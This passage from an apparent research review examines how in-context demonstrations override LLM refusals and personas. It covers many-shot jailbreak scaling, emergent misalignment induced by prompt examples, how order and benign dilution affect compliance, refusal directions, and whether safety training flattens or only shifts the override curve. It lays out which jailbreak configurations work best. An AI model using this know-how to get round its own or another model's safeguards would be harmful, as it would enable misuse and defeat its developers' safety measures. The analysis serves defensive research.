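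Bigelow and colleagues traced the persona curves more finely, at 25 lengths from 0 to 128 demonstrations, with 100 random sets of demonstrations at each length. Three of their five personas were the "dark triad" of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). The other two were moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The models adopted these personas after so few demonstrations that the curves had long flat stretches near 100%, which the researchers had to give less weight when fitting their formula.

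Narcissism crossed over later than the other four personas, although the questions had the same format and the same two possible answers. Steering also affected it less. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the answers in this set distinguish a narcissist from an ordinary assistant less clearly. In the belief model, that would mean a smaller γ (the weight of each demonstration) rather than a lower b (the starting log odds). Two dispositions that training made equally strong can therefore have different crossover points, so comparing only those points can be misleading.

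The number of examples needed also depends on model size. Llama-3.1-70B began to match the personas after a few examples, while the smaller models often needed more. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that larger models learn faster from demonstrations. Comparing one model's refusals with a different model's personas is therefore weak evidence of how the dispositions themselves differ.

### Personas in open-ended answers

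A model that answers yes to "Is this something you would say?" is describing itself, and it could describe itself as a narcissist and still give considerate advice. Research on emergent misalignment comes closer to measuring conduct. In emergent misalignment, a model learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving risky financial advice, and then behaves badly on unrelated topics. Researchers first saw this after fine-tuning, and Afonin and colleagues later found that examples in a prompt could also cause it.

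Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave models eight examples of reckless advice about either finance or extreme sports, then asked 64 questions, many of them on other subjects. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers about 30% of the time, compared with less than 1% when the same advice appeared as documents to consult. When asked about isolation after a move abroad, for instance, it recommended cutting off existing social support. On a separate set of questions, chosen to bring out bad traits, the rate passed 50%. Eight examples can thus take Gemini past the crossover point, but only on questions like these.

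Among other models, Grok 4.1 showed a smaller effect of about 11 percentage points with the financial examples, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. Open models from the Qwen and Mistral families showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples, and mostly refused or became incoherent. By contrast, Mistral 7B adopted malevolent traits after about 128 examples in Anthropic's yes/no test. Examples may easily override a model's persona only when a one-word answer counts as adopting a new one.

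The two tests also used different kinds of examples. Anthropic's demonstrations showed the trait that the final question tested, while Liu and colleagues' examples covered one narrow subject and the model had to generalise from it. Claude 2.0 also kept refusing deception requests after demonstrations that all came from one other category. So part of the resistance in GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 may be due to narrow examples rather than a strong default personality.

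In Gemini, the financial examples had the strongest effect when there were two to eight of them. The effect weakened in longer contexts, as refusals became more common. The belief model can't produce this decline. It may be that a long run of reckless advice is easier to recognise as harmful than a short one, so the same examples that should weaken a refusal also help to trigger it. Nobody has tested this, but if it is true, refusals respond to examples quite differently from the meanings of labels.

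It is also debatable whether emergent misalignment is a change of persona. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that it is not when fine-tuning causes it. Their fine-tuned models answered less maliciously the further a question was from the training examples, with distance measured in the original model's internal activity. Models prompted to adopt an evil persona did not show this pattern.

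The effect of examples in Gemini's prompt looks more like that of a persona in this respect. On the 35 questions unrelated to finance, physical risk, medicine or illegality, 28.6% of answers were misaligned after the financial examples and 31.4% after the sports ones, about the same as on all 64 questions. This is only weak evidence, because Liu and colleagues sorted the questions by subject and did not measure their distance inside the network from the examples.

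### Personas and rotated labels

Bigelow and colleagues also ran the closest direct comparison between personas and word meanings. They gave a model sentences from financial news with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" rotated, so that each label had another's meaning. Their formula predicted these curves almost as closely as the persona curves (a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.98). But the model needed substantially more demonstrations to adopt the rotated labels than the personas.

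One might expect the opposite result if resistance came mainly from deliberate training, because post-training suppresses malevolent personas, while nobody trains a model to keep the usual meaning of "neutral". The result suggests that a default supported by a lot of pretraining text can outlast one that post-training added later. Refusals also come mostly from post-training, so by this reasoning they should be among the weaker defaults.

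However, the comparison has several confounds. Most obviously, the personas had two possible answers and the sentiment task had three. If each label has a different meaning, two labels can be matched to two meanings in only two ways, so a single flipped example identifies the swap. Three labels can be matched to three meanings in six ways, so identifying a three-way rotation takes at least two examples with different labels.

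In Krishna Kumar's results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, eight demonstrations brought the model to the crossover point on film reviews with two labels swapped, but nowhere near it on news stories with four labels rotated in a cycle. The model is probably about equally familiar with the usual meanings of "positive" and "sports", which suggests that much of the difference comes from how hard the new rule is to work out.

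An example of a persona may also provide more evidence than an example of a flipped label. Pretraining text contains many narcissists, so a model may need only a few answers to recognise one. Very few documents consistently call good financial news "neutral", so the model has to construct that rule from the examples. In Xie and colleagues' terms, the persona is a concept with a reasonable prior, while the label rotation may hardly count as a concept.

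The result therefore supports the narrow claim that this three-way rotation took more demonstrations than these five yes/no personas. It doesn't show that word meanings in general are stronger defaults than personalities, and it is only weak evidence for a prediction about refusals.

### Refusals and personas on the same model

Arora and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on both harmful requests and yes/no questions about the dark triad. In their Bayesian scaling law, the efficiency E (how much each example counts) and the limit p (the probability at which the curve levels off) are relevant to the comparison.

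| Behaviour | Efficiency E | Limit p |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.035 | 0.39 |
| Narcissism questions | 0.026 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Psychopathy questions | 0.064 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Machiavellianism questions | 0.067 | 0.99 to 1.00 |

(The persona limits are ranges because Arora and colleagues modelled answers that expressed the trait together with answers that rejected it, and each kind has its own limit.)

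The efficiency for harmful answers falls within the range for personas. This fits the idea that refusals are defaults of the same kind, but efficiency (E) is only one factor in a demonstration's weight, which is E × ln(p/q), where q is the probability of the example under the default. Since q can differ between refusals and personas, equal efficiencies don't imply equal slopes.

The estimated limits for harmful answers and personas differ greatly, but there are good reasons to doubt that 0.39 is a real ceiling on Llama's compliance. Arora and colleagues filled a context of about 8,000 tokens, which holds more than 200 yes/no questions but only about 20 harmful answers of the length Anthropic used, so the limit for harmful answers is largely an extrapolation. The law also fitted the harmful answers much less closely than the personas. If the ceiling were real, Llama's persona answers would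 reach 100% while its compliance levelled off well below that, much as the separate-gate hypothesis predicts.

The measure also matters here, because it counted help only when the response began with the fixed opening phrase. In Dai and Patel's experiment, which used a judge and different requests, the same model complied about 51% of the time when 48 of the 64 demonstrations were harmful. Llama's compliance can therefore rise above 39%, at least on requests it refuses less firmly.

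#### Refusals and two-way labels

Dai and Patel's results also allow a rough comparison with flipped film-review labels on this model. The eight flipped demonstrations moved its log odds of giving the wrong label by about 2.3, while the 48 harmful ones moved its log odds of complying by only about 0.7. With no demonstrations, Llama complied with 34% of the requests but mislabeled only 10% of the reviews, so the refusals started closer to the crossover point. A stronger starting point therefore can't explain why the refusals took more demonstrations.

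This seems to show that each demonstration has less effect on a refusal than on a label. In the belief model with α = 0.5, the figures imply a γ of about 0.8 for the labels and 0.1 for the refusals. But a compliance rate averages over requests that may differ greatly, and averaging can hide most of a change.

Suppose Llama always answers a third of the requests, and demonstrations raise its log odds of answering each of the others from −6 to −2. The average compliance rate rises only from about 33% to 41%, a shift in log odds of about 0.3 instead of 4. The log odds probably vary less from one film review to another, so the eightfold difference in γ could come largely from the averaging.

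### The results side by side

The refusal results below come from Anthropic and from Dai and Patel. The yes/no persona results come from Anthropic and from Bigelow and colleagues, and the open-ended persona result comes from Liu and colleagues. The label results come from Krishna Kumar and from Bigelow and colleagues. The examples of a fixed answer habit come from O'Brien and colleagues' tests with altered arithmetic.

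| Disposition | Model | Measure | Demonstrations to override | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of deception requests | Claude 2.0 | Judged answers | Between 64 and 205 | One model from 2023 |
| Refusal of mixed requests | Llama-3.1-8B | Judged answers | About 48, alongside 16 harmless ones | The model answered 34% with no demonstrations |
| Refusal of mixed requests | GPT-OSS-20B | Judged answers | More than 128, if any number is enough | Small changes in probability don't show |
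| Yes/no persona | Claude 2.0 and four others | Probability of yes or no | Fewer than about 128 | Self-description, not conduct |
| Yes/no persona | Llama-3.1-8B | Probability of yes or no | Fewer than 128 | Researchers chose personas that models learn quickly |
| Persona in open-ended answers | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Judged answers | Not reached on average with 8 | Narrow examples; the effect fades in longer contexts |
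| Two flipped labels | Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy | About 8 | 50% could also mean confusion |
| Three rotated labels | Llama-3.1-8B | Probability of the rotated label | Substantially more than for the personas | A harder rule to work out |
| Ordinary arithmetic | GPT-5 | Accuracy | 8 or fewer | The model reasons before it answers |
| Ordinary arithmetic | Qwen2.5 7B | Accuracy | More than 512 | The model may fail to learn the new rule |

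The comparison among the five personas is the most reliable because all five were tested with the same model, format, measure and number of possible answers. It shows that dispositions of the same kind can have different crossover points. The comparison between personas and rotated labels also uses a single model but doesn't control for the difficulty of the rule.

The best evidence that refusals outlast personas comes from Claude 2.0, because both tests used that model and the gap was fairly wide. Anthropic also found that Claude 2.0 almost completely adopted a habit of insulting people. Insulting someone is a behavior and takes more than one word, so answer length alone probably doesn't explain why the refusals lasted longer. However, the insults followed harmless requests, which a model has less reason to refuse.

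Comparisons across models are unsound because choosing a different pair of models could reverse almost any ranking of the dispositions. Some models stopped refusing after one demonstration, while GPT-OSS-20B still refused after 128. The two arithmetic rows show as large a spread.

The equal-default hypothesis therefore looks doubtful for Claude 2.0, where refusals seem to have been the stronger default. These results don't show whether compliance started at lower odds or each demonstration counted for less. In the belief model with γ = 0.5 and α = 0.5, a behaviour with starting log odds of −2 crosses over at 16 demonstrations, and one with −6 crosses over at 144. The crossover points can therefore differ ninefold even if the model learns both behaviours equally fast.

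### An experiment with matched dispositions

A better test would use one model and one measure, and compare dispositions that start from the same log odds. Without demonstrations, the researcher would first measure how likely the model is to comply with each of many harmful requests, answer each of many questions in character, and give the flipped label to each of many reviews. The researcher would then select items from each set with similar starting probabilities, say around 2% (log odds of about −4), and trace an override curve for each.

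If refusals differ from the other dispositions only in starting strength, the matched curves should coincide. If each demonstration counts for less against a refusal, the refusal curves should rise more slowly from the same starting point. Under the separate-gate hypothesis, the refusal curves should stay flat or level off while the others continue to rise. Matching would rule out starting strength as the explanation for any remaining difference, which existing comparisons can't do.

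Yes-or-no questions are convenient for measuring personas but have no natural equivalent for refusals. Judged answers would work for all three dispositions if the persona questions asked for advice or a decision instead of a self-description, and if the label task had two labels. Sampling is feasible when the behaviour's starting probability is 2%, since 1,000 answers would contain about 20 examples. At one in a million, sampling would be impractical, and the researcher would have to use the model's token probabilities.

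If the researcher selected items by their measured probability, some would also score near 2% only by chance. Their scores would move back towards their true values in the next measurement, which could look like an effect of the demonstrations. The researcher could avoid this by using one batch of answers to select the items and another to estimate their starting probabilities.

The demonstrations should also be similar in length, and each should leave the model with two options. A control with meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar" would show how quickly the model learns from examples when it has no default to overcome. A second control, with harmless demonstrations of the same length, would separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of a longer prompt. The curves should continue well past 128 demonstrations, since GPT-OSS-20B's flat curve stops there.

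Even a well-run comparison would leave out the refusals developers care most about, those for requests a model almost never answers, because few reviews or persona questions start from such low odds. Researchers could address this by training an equally strong but harmless disposition, for example by fine-tuning the model to decline gardening questions as reliably as it declines dangerous requests. If demonstrations overrode the gardening refusals much sooner than the safety refusals, harmfulness itself would seem to matter, not just the amount of training. Safety refusals would look much more like ordinary defaults if overriding each kind took about the same number of demonstrations.

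Arora and colleagues have come closest to this design. They used the same model for refusals and personas and measured word probabilities for both. But they didn't match the starting odds, they compared a phrase with a single word, and their prompts held roughly ten times as many persona questions as harmful answers. Repeating the comparison with matched items and a longer context would fix most of these problems, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct accepts prompts of up to 128,000 tokens.

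## Does it matter what the demonstrations show and where they stand?

In an experiment Dai and Patel ran in June 2026, 16 harmful demonstrations among 48 harmless ones either raised Gemma-4-31B's compliance rate from 22% to 51% or barely raised it, depending on their order. The simplest version of the belief model can't explain this difference, because it treats every demonstration as one unit of evidence wherever it appears in the prompt. Dai and Patel also found that some demonstrations of helpful answers make a model less likely to comply with a harmful request.

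### Harmless and harmful demonstrations

All of Dai and Patel's demonstrations show an assistant giving a helpful answer, but some of the requests are harmful and others are not. They compared three hypotheses about how the two kinds combine:

- Under the total-count hypothesis, the context teaches a general rule that the assistant answers requests, so only the total number of demonstrations matters.
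- Under the harmful-count hypothesis, only the harmful demonstrations matter. The model already answers harmless requests, so further examples of this tell it nothing new.
- Under the joint-count hypothesis, both numbers matter. Harmless demonstrations could increase compliance with harmful requests (amplification) or reduce it (dilution).

Dai and Patel tested the total-count hypothesis by keeping the total number of demonstrations fixed and varying the harmful share from zero to 100%. Compliance generally rose with the harmful share in Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma, which rules out the hypothesis for those models. It also rose when the harmless demonstrations matched the harmful ones in length and style, so a longer context alone doesn't explain the effect.

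To choose between the other two hypotheses, they put 8, 16 or 32 harmful demonstrations in the context, varied the number of harmless ones, and fitted a logistic regression:

log odds of complying = β₀ + β₁ × log(H + 1) + β₂ × log(B + 1)

H is the number of harmful demonstrations and B the number of harmless (benign) ones. Under the harmful-count hypothesis, β₂ is zero. A positive β₂ means amplification, and a negative one means dilution. The last column below shows what each coefficient implies for a context that gains 31 harmless demonstrations, assuming natural logarithms.

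| Model | β₂ | Odds of complying multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.20 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.18 | 0.54 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.01 (not significant) | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.03 | 1.12 |

In Llama, mixing in enough harmless demonstrations more than cancelled the effect of the harmful ones. With 16 harmful and 48 harmless demonstrations, Llama complied about 10 percentage points less often than with no demonstrations.

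OLMo's result is what the belief model predicts if the only two possibilities are an ordinary assistant and one that answers everything. Both would answer a harmless question, so a harmless demonstration doesn't favour either. Dai and Patel suggest that in Llama and Gemma the harmless demonstrations reinforce the character of a helpful and harmless assistant. This is consistent with Bayes' rule if the questions also count as evidence, since a conversation full of ordinary questions is more typical of an ordinary assistant than a conversation in which every user wants help with a crime.

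Another explanation is that models respond to the proportion of harmful demonstrations rather than their number. Anthropic's averaging attention head would behave this way, since each harmless demonstration reduces the weight of the harmful ones. If only the proportion mattered, β₁ and β₂ would have about the same size and opposite signs. Dai and Patel report only β₂, so we can't tell from their regression whether this explanation is right.

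The coefficients may also understate how much effect harmless demonstrations can have, because order mattered a great deal and the harmless demonstrations in these contexts always came first, as far as possible from the final question.

### The effect of order

Dai and Patel next used 32 harmful and 32 harmless demonstrations and changed only their order. Compliance was highest when the harmful demonstrations came last and lowest when harmless ones came between them and the final question. Putting the harmful demonstrations last rather than first raised compliance by 35 percentage points for Gemma, 19 for Llama and 13 for OLMo. GPT-OSS-20B's compliance varied by only one or two points.

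An ideal Bayesian who treated the demonstrations as independent would not show such a gap, and neither would Anthropic's averaging attention head. Both accounts might still describe the average over many random orders, but they cannot predict what a model will do with a particular conversation, where the order is not random.

A more specific problem with the belief model is its discount for later demonstrations. If this discount depended on position in the prompt, the first 32 of 64 demonstrations would carry about twice the weight of the last 32 (with α = 0.5), but later demonstrations actually carry more weight.

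A simple repair is to make the discount depend on the distance back from the final question instead, so that the nearest demonstration counts most. When all the demonstrations are of one kind, the total evidence and the override curve stay the same. Both versions therefore fit Bigelow and colleagues' data equally well, because all the demonstrations in each of their prompts supported the same behaviour. In mixed contexts, however, the repaired version correctly predicts that later demonstrations have more influence.

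The discount on earlier demonstrations can't be very steep, though. Gupta and colleagues estimated that the weight Llama gives a coin flip is multiplied by 0.88 with each new flip. At that rate, the last 32 demonstrations would hold about 98% of the weight, and the earlier ones would hardly matter. Yet in a 64-demonstration context, Llama's compliance was about 10 percentage points higher when the last 48 demonstrations were harmful than when only the last 32 were. A power-law discount with α = 0.5 gives the last 32 only about two-thirds of the weight, so the earlier ones could account for this increase.

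Recency isn't the only influence. When three-quarters of the demonstrations were harmful, Gemma complied slightly more often in one of the mixed arrangements than with the harmful demonstrations last (72.5% against 68.3%). When only a quarter were harmful, Llama complied slightly more often with them at the start than scattered throughout. These differences are small compared with the main effect, but discounting demonstrations by distance alone wouldn't produce the Llama result.

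### Signs of a gate

Dai and Patel tested whether refusal works as a gate, using demonstrations in which every answer opened with the same phrase, either a neutral label or a cheerful offer to help. If refusal does work as a gate, a refusal should contain no trace of the phrase.

Gemma copied the offer to help in 52.1% of its compliant answers but only 0.1% of its refusals. Llama copied the offer in 51.5% of its refusals and the neutral label in 86.9% of them. Dai and Patel conclude that Gemma's refusals override everything it has picked up from the context, while Llama treats format and compliance as independent decisions.

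Llama's results also show that two behaviours can respond very differently to the same context. When 16 of the 64 demonstrations were harmful, Llama copied the neutral label in at least 86% of its answers but complied less often than it did with no demonstrations. Part of the reason must be that a model has a strong default against complying but no strong default against starting an answer with a label.

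Gemma's 0.1% is the best evidence so far that a refusal can act as a gate, but it has two weaknesses. First, Gemma copied the neutral label in only 0.3% to 2.9% of all its answers, which is too little copying to say that its refusals suppress it. Second, the remaining evidence comes from the offer to help, which isn't neutral formatting. An answer that begins by offering help will usually go on to give it, so copying the phrase and complying would tend to occur together even without a gate.

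Gemma also complied 19 to 23 percentage points less often when the demonstrated answers began with an explicit offer to help. If Gemma simply added up the evidence in its context, the offer should have made it more likely to comply. Dai and Patel suggest that the offer may have made the demonstrations easier to recognise as an attack or disrupted the way Gemma normally answers.

Harmful demonstrations raised compliance more in Gemma than in any other model in the study, so even if Gemma has a gate, it isn't the kind the separate-gate hypothesis describes. Its refusals may be all-or-nothing and still depend on evidence from the context.

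GPT-OSS-20B is a better candidate because it almost never copied either phrase when it refused, and harmful demonstrations hardly changed how often it complied. But in Reblitz-Richardson's tests, reasoning that argued for refusing led it to refuse all seven harmless requests, and reasoning that argued for answering led it to comply with six of ten requests it had consistently refused. The samples are tiny, but the two studies suggest a gate that responds to the model's reasoning and not to demonstrations.

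### Warnings and examples of refusal

If demonstrations are evidence, examples of an assistant refusing should restore refusals. Anthropic tried this in 2024 by putting 20 of Claude 2.0's own refusals before a series of harmful demonstrations. With 205 harmful demonstrations, the refusals cut the rate of harmful answers to deception requests only from 61% to 54%, whereas a written warning cut it to 2%. On the log-odds scale, the warning had about 15 times the effect of the 20 refusals.

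The weak effect of the refusals is roughly what a simple count would predict. If each refusal cancelled one harmful demonstration, 185 of the 205 would remain, and with α = 0.5 the total evidence would fall by only 5%. But the refusals were also as far from the question as possible, which may have weakened their effect. The warning appeared both before the demonstrations and after the question, so its advantage could come from its position, from being an explicit instruction, or both.

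Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, tested the effect of position separately from number by adding one refusal example at different points in prompts with 32 harmful demonstrations. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers 63.5% of the time without the example, 58.0% with it at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end, after the question. Ten refusal examples inserted by an older method reduced the rate only to 55.0%.

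| Model | Harmful answers without the example | With one refusal at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% |

A single refusal remained effective against 256 demonstrations of compliance with harmful requests, which wouldn't be possible if every demonstration counted equally. Bayes' rule allows it, because an assistant that answers everything would almost never refuse, so one refusal is nearly enough to refute the hypothesis that the assistant is of that kind. A single "dog" label had a similar effect in Liu's experiment. But a refutation should work equally well at the start of the prompt, and the refusal was less effective there.

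There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect. First, Chen and colleagues report conflicting figures for Qwen's rate without the example. In one place they give 39.5% at 32 demonstrations, and in another they give 22.0% at 32 and 39.5% only at 256. The reduction would be large from either figure. The second reason is more serious. The prompt now ends with a refusal of a different request, so the model might continue in the same way without considering the original question, and an automatic judge would label the result safe.

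Chen and colleagues' results on two other kinds of jailbreak increase this suspicion. Success rates of up to 100% dropped to exactly zero in all 16 combinations of model, jailbreak and test set, which is unusually uniform. But the example hardly affected responses to harmless questions. Llama's score on school mathematics problems fell from 78.1% to 77.8%, and the share of harmless requests it wrongly refused in one test set rose from 9.0% to 9.2%. Its responses must therefore still have depended on the question in most cases.

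Examples of refusal are less reliable in other settings. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) added three of them to a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation) that already told the model to be safe. Averaged over four test sets, the examples reduced the share of safe answers by 0.9 percentage points with one version of the instructions and by 4.0 with another, both less than the standard deviation of 5.4 points. The instructions alone had already made most of the models safe more than 90% of the time, which left little room for improvement, but on this evidence a few early refusals don't help much.

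A refusal earlier in a conversation can have the opposite effect. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested nine commercial models on requests for contentious opinions, which they sometimes decline. After the model refused an unrelated request, compliance was significantly lower in five models and higher in two. After it answered a harmless factual question, compliance was lower in all nine. The second result resembles the dilution in Llama and Gemma, although asking for opinions about institutions is very different from asking for dangerous instructions.

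Jordan also cites an observational result from Singhania and colleagues. Conversations designed to elicit harmful answers succeeded 54.7% of the time overall, but 6.6% of the time when the model's first response was a refusal. The requests a model refuses at once are probably ones it would have kept refusing anyway, so this doesn't show that the first refusal caused the later ones.

### What changes inside the model

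A network's internal activity might show whether demonstrations act on the refusal itself or on something that comes before it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) reports that one direction in the activity of each chat model tested seemed to control refusal. Removing it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

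Later studies complicate that conclusion. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found a cone of infinitely many directions, each of which can influence refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared the directions for eleven categories of refusal. The directions typically had a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, but steering along any of them had much the same effect. Partly separate directions might help explain why demonstrations about discrimination left Claude 2.0's refusals about deception intact, though nobody has looked for them in that model.

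To tell whether refusal is a gate or a default, we need to measure how activity along the refusal direction changes as demonstrations accumulate. The existence of that direction doesn't favour a gate over a default, because personas also have directions, and personas follow the belief model closely.

Chen and colleagues come closest to measuring this. They recorded the activity of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B at the last token of a prompt that ended with a harmful question, and reduced it to two dimensions chosen to capture most of the variation among ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. With one harmful demonstration, the activity lay among the harmful prompts. It moved steadily away with 2, 4 and 8 demonstrations, and by 16 it lay among the harmless prompts.

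This drift is suggestive but hard to interpret, because harmful and harmless prompts differ both in how harmful they are and in whether the model is about to refuse them. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), summarising earlier work, places harmfulness mainly at the last token of the request and refusal at the tokens after it. A measurement at the end of the prompt may therefore mostly reflect the coming refusal. If so, the drift would be another measure of the change in behaviour and would not explain it.

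The distinction matters because a model's representation of harmfulness can change separately from its refusal. In one task in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, steering along the harmfulness direction and steering along the refusal direction had opposite effects. According to *Minionese* (2026), that work also found that a model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal. Harmful demonstrations might therefore lead the model to represent a dangerous request as harmless, or they might weaken the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Chen and colleagues' plot fits both possibilities.

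The choice of two dimensions is another weakness. Their method keeps the dimensions in which activity varies most, but Reblitz-Richardson found that the refusal direction in Olmo 3 lies among those in which it varies least. If Llama and Qwen are similar, the plot could miss much of what happens to refusal. The plot also has no comparison with harmless demonstrations. Any 16 questions and answers would change the activity at the end of a prompt, so it isn't clear how much of the drift comes from harmful content.

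#### The fine-tuning analogy

Chen and colleagues explain the drift as "implicit fine-tuning", meaning that reading harmful demonstrations affects a model as a brief round of training on them would. In their derivation, N demonstrations shift the representation of the final question by approximately

shift = −(η/N) × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)

where η is the size of the training step and each g is the effect that training on one demonstration would have on that representation.

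Chen and colleagues' derivation supports less than they claim. It assumes that the context acts like a training step and then calculates what a small step would do, so it doesn't prove that the two are equivalent. They cite an earlier result that, within one part of a network, context has the same effect as a temporary change to its weights. But the formula for that change doesn't include the model's error in predicting the demonstrated answers, which is what fine-tuning reduces. The approximation also holds only for small steps, whereas a switch from refusing to complying is a large change. They acknowledge that it doesn't capture every detail of the architecture or safety training.

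The formula also doesn't explain why the shift grows with the number of demonstrations, which is the effect it was meant to explain. It divides by N, so it gives an average, and the average of 100 similar demonstrations is no larger than the average of ten. The shift would grow only if the step size grew too, and the derivation doesn't show that it does.

The refusal example fits the theory even less well. The theory requires the example to move the question's representation back towards refusal, but an example placed after the question can't do this, because in these models a token's representation depends only on the text before it. The example can only affect the answer, which the model writes after reading both. And since a sum is the same in any order, the formula predicts that the example will work equally well anywhere in the prompt. In Chen and colleagues' own tests, it worked well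 only at the end.

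## Does safety training flatten the curve or only shift it?

Two teams have trained models specifically to resist long series of harmful demonstrations, with different results. In 2024 Anthropic found that this training raised the starting point of the override curve but did not change its slope, so enough demonstrations could still overcome a refusal. In 2025 Ackerman and Panickssery used about 4,000 training examples to make the curve almost flat on most of their tests. In the belief model, Anthropic's result would correspond to a lower b (the starting log odds), and a flatter curve to a lower γ (the weight of each demonstration).

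### Ordinary safety training

Anthropic first studied general post-training, which teaches a model to be helpful, honest and harmless. It measured the override curve for insults at several points during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the curves for insults and deception requests during reinforcement learning (RL). The intercept rose during training, so a few demonstrations were less likely to produce the undesired answers. The exponent did not fall, so further demonstrations reduced the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of those answers as quickly as before.

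A higher intercept can still provide a lot of protection. Claude 2.0's curves for harmful requests have an exponent of roughly 0.08. With that exponent and no floor, a 10% rise in the starting NLL more than triples the number of demonstrations needed to reach any given NLL, because 1.1^(1/0.08) is about 3.3. Anthropic accepted that a higher intercept might be enough for a model with a limited prompt length, but doubted it would be a lasting solution, partly because other kinds of jailbreak can lower the intercept again.

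RL can also raise the NLL for a reason unrelated to safety. If it concentrates a model's probability on the most likely wording, every other wording becomes less likely, whether harmful or not. Anthropic tested this by adjusting Claude 2.0's temperature, since a higher temperature spreads probability more evenly. The best temperature, 1.3, lowered the NLL of insults by much less than RL had raised it, so this effect explains only a small part of the increase.

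Arora and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by fitting their Bayesian scaling law to Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. The post-trained version had a lower prior for harmful answers and for the three dark-triad personas. With enough demonstrations, however, the fitted posterior for these behaviours still rose to nearly 1. Arora and colleagues conclude that post-training made the unsafe behaviours less likely at the start but no harder to learn from the prompt. They suggest that developers may use too little computing power for post-training, compared with pretraining, to have a larger effect.

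This conclusion is better supported for personas than for refusals. Even with a belief close to 1, the probability of a harmful answer levels off at a limit p, estimated at 0.39 for the post-trained model. If the base model's limit was higher, post-training lowered the limit as well as the prior. There is some sign of this, because the post-trained model generally learned better from demonstrations than the base model did, but not on harmful requests. However, the base model got worse in long prompts, which makes the two models' curves hard to compare.

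### Training on prompts full of demonstrations

General post-training data contain few long series of harmful demonstrations, so Anthropic next tried training on such series directly. In its SFT data, the demonstrated questions, the demonstrated answers and the final question could each be harmless or harmful, which gave eight combinations, but the final answer was always harmless. Training prompts had 1 to 10 demonstrations, and test prompts had up to 30.

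Over roughly a billion tokens of this training, the intercept for harmful answers rose but the exponent hardly changed. Anthropic then tried RL on an early version of Claude Instant, a lighter Claude model, replacing the usual safety prompts with series of up to 10 demonstrations and using a preference model to penalise harmful answers. The intercept rose again and the exponent stayed the same. Using such series for up to half of all training prompts made no qualitative difference.

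The higher intercept after RL may overstate the gain in safety. RL also raised the NLL of harmless reference answers, probably because the model's style had drifted away from the style of those answers, as Anthropic suggests. The same drift could account for some of the rise in NLL on harmful answers.

Anthropic also found no significant change in K, the floor below which the NLL never falls. Raising K would be as useful as lowering the exponent, but an experiment with at most 30 demonstrations could easily miss a higher floor. For example, if the NLL falls from 300 with one demonstration to about 228 with 30, a power law with no floor and one with a floor of 100 can both fit these two points, and they differ by no more than about 0.6% in between.

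When the demonstrations showed harmless behaviour, SFT brought the slope of one of Anthropic's curves close to zero, because the model had already learned to give such answers. A flat curve can therefore mean that a model has nothing more to learn from the demonstrations, rather than that it resists them.

### Changes beyond the prior

In small networks, post-training can change more than the prior. Arora and colleagues had trained networks of up to 114 million parameters on artificial text. They trained these networks further to favour one of the five hidden processes, then used the Bayesian law to see what had changed.

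Small amounts of SFT on the favoured process mainly changed the priors. Larger amounts also reduced the networks' knowledge of the other four processes, meaning the probability they gave to a correct continuation once they had identified the process. Bigger networks needed more SFT before their priors shifted. If this holds for chat assistants, a larger model would need more safety training to suppress a behaviour to the same degree.

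Direct preference optimisation (DPO) had a broader effect than SFT, even with a tenth as much data. The chosen text came from the favoured process and the rejected text from one of the others, yet DPO reduced the networks' knowledge of all five processes, including the favoured one. This is a known weakness of DPO, which rewards only the gap between chosen and rejected text, so the probabilities of both can fall. As DPO continued, all four formulas that Arora and colleagues compared fitted the curves less well.

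Less knowledge of a process means a lower p, so enough DPO could cap a behaviour, much as the separate-gate hypothesis predicts. In this experiment, though, it also damaged the behaviour it was meant to encourage. Real post-training is probably light enough to change mainly the prior. The largest SFT runs in the experiment used as much text as five passes through the pretraining data, while Olmo 3's SFT data are a tiny fraction of its pretraining data.

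#### DPO in a full-size model

Dai and Patel tested a similar question on OLMo-3.1-32B, using the versions its developers released after SFT, after DPO and after a final stage of RL with verifiable rewards. They repeated their regression for each version to estimate β₂, the effect of harmless demonstrations on the log odds of complying with a harmful request.

| Version of OLMo-3.1-32B | β₂ | Odds of complying with 31 more harmless demonstrations |
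|---|---|---|
| After SFT | +0.09 | Multiplied by 1.38 |
| After DPO | −0.01 (not significant) | Multiplied by 0.96 |
| After RL | −0.01 (not significant) | Multiplied by 0.96 |

After SFT alone, examples of an assistant answering innocent questions made OLMo more likely to answer dangerous ones, seemingly because it learned from them that the assistant is generally cooperative. This effect disappeared after DPO. RL then lowered compliance further without changing the slope, β₂, so in this respect RL only shifted the curve, while DPO changed its slope.

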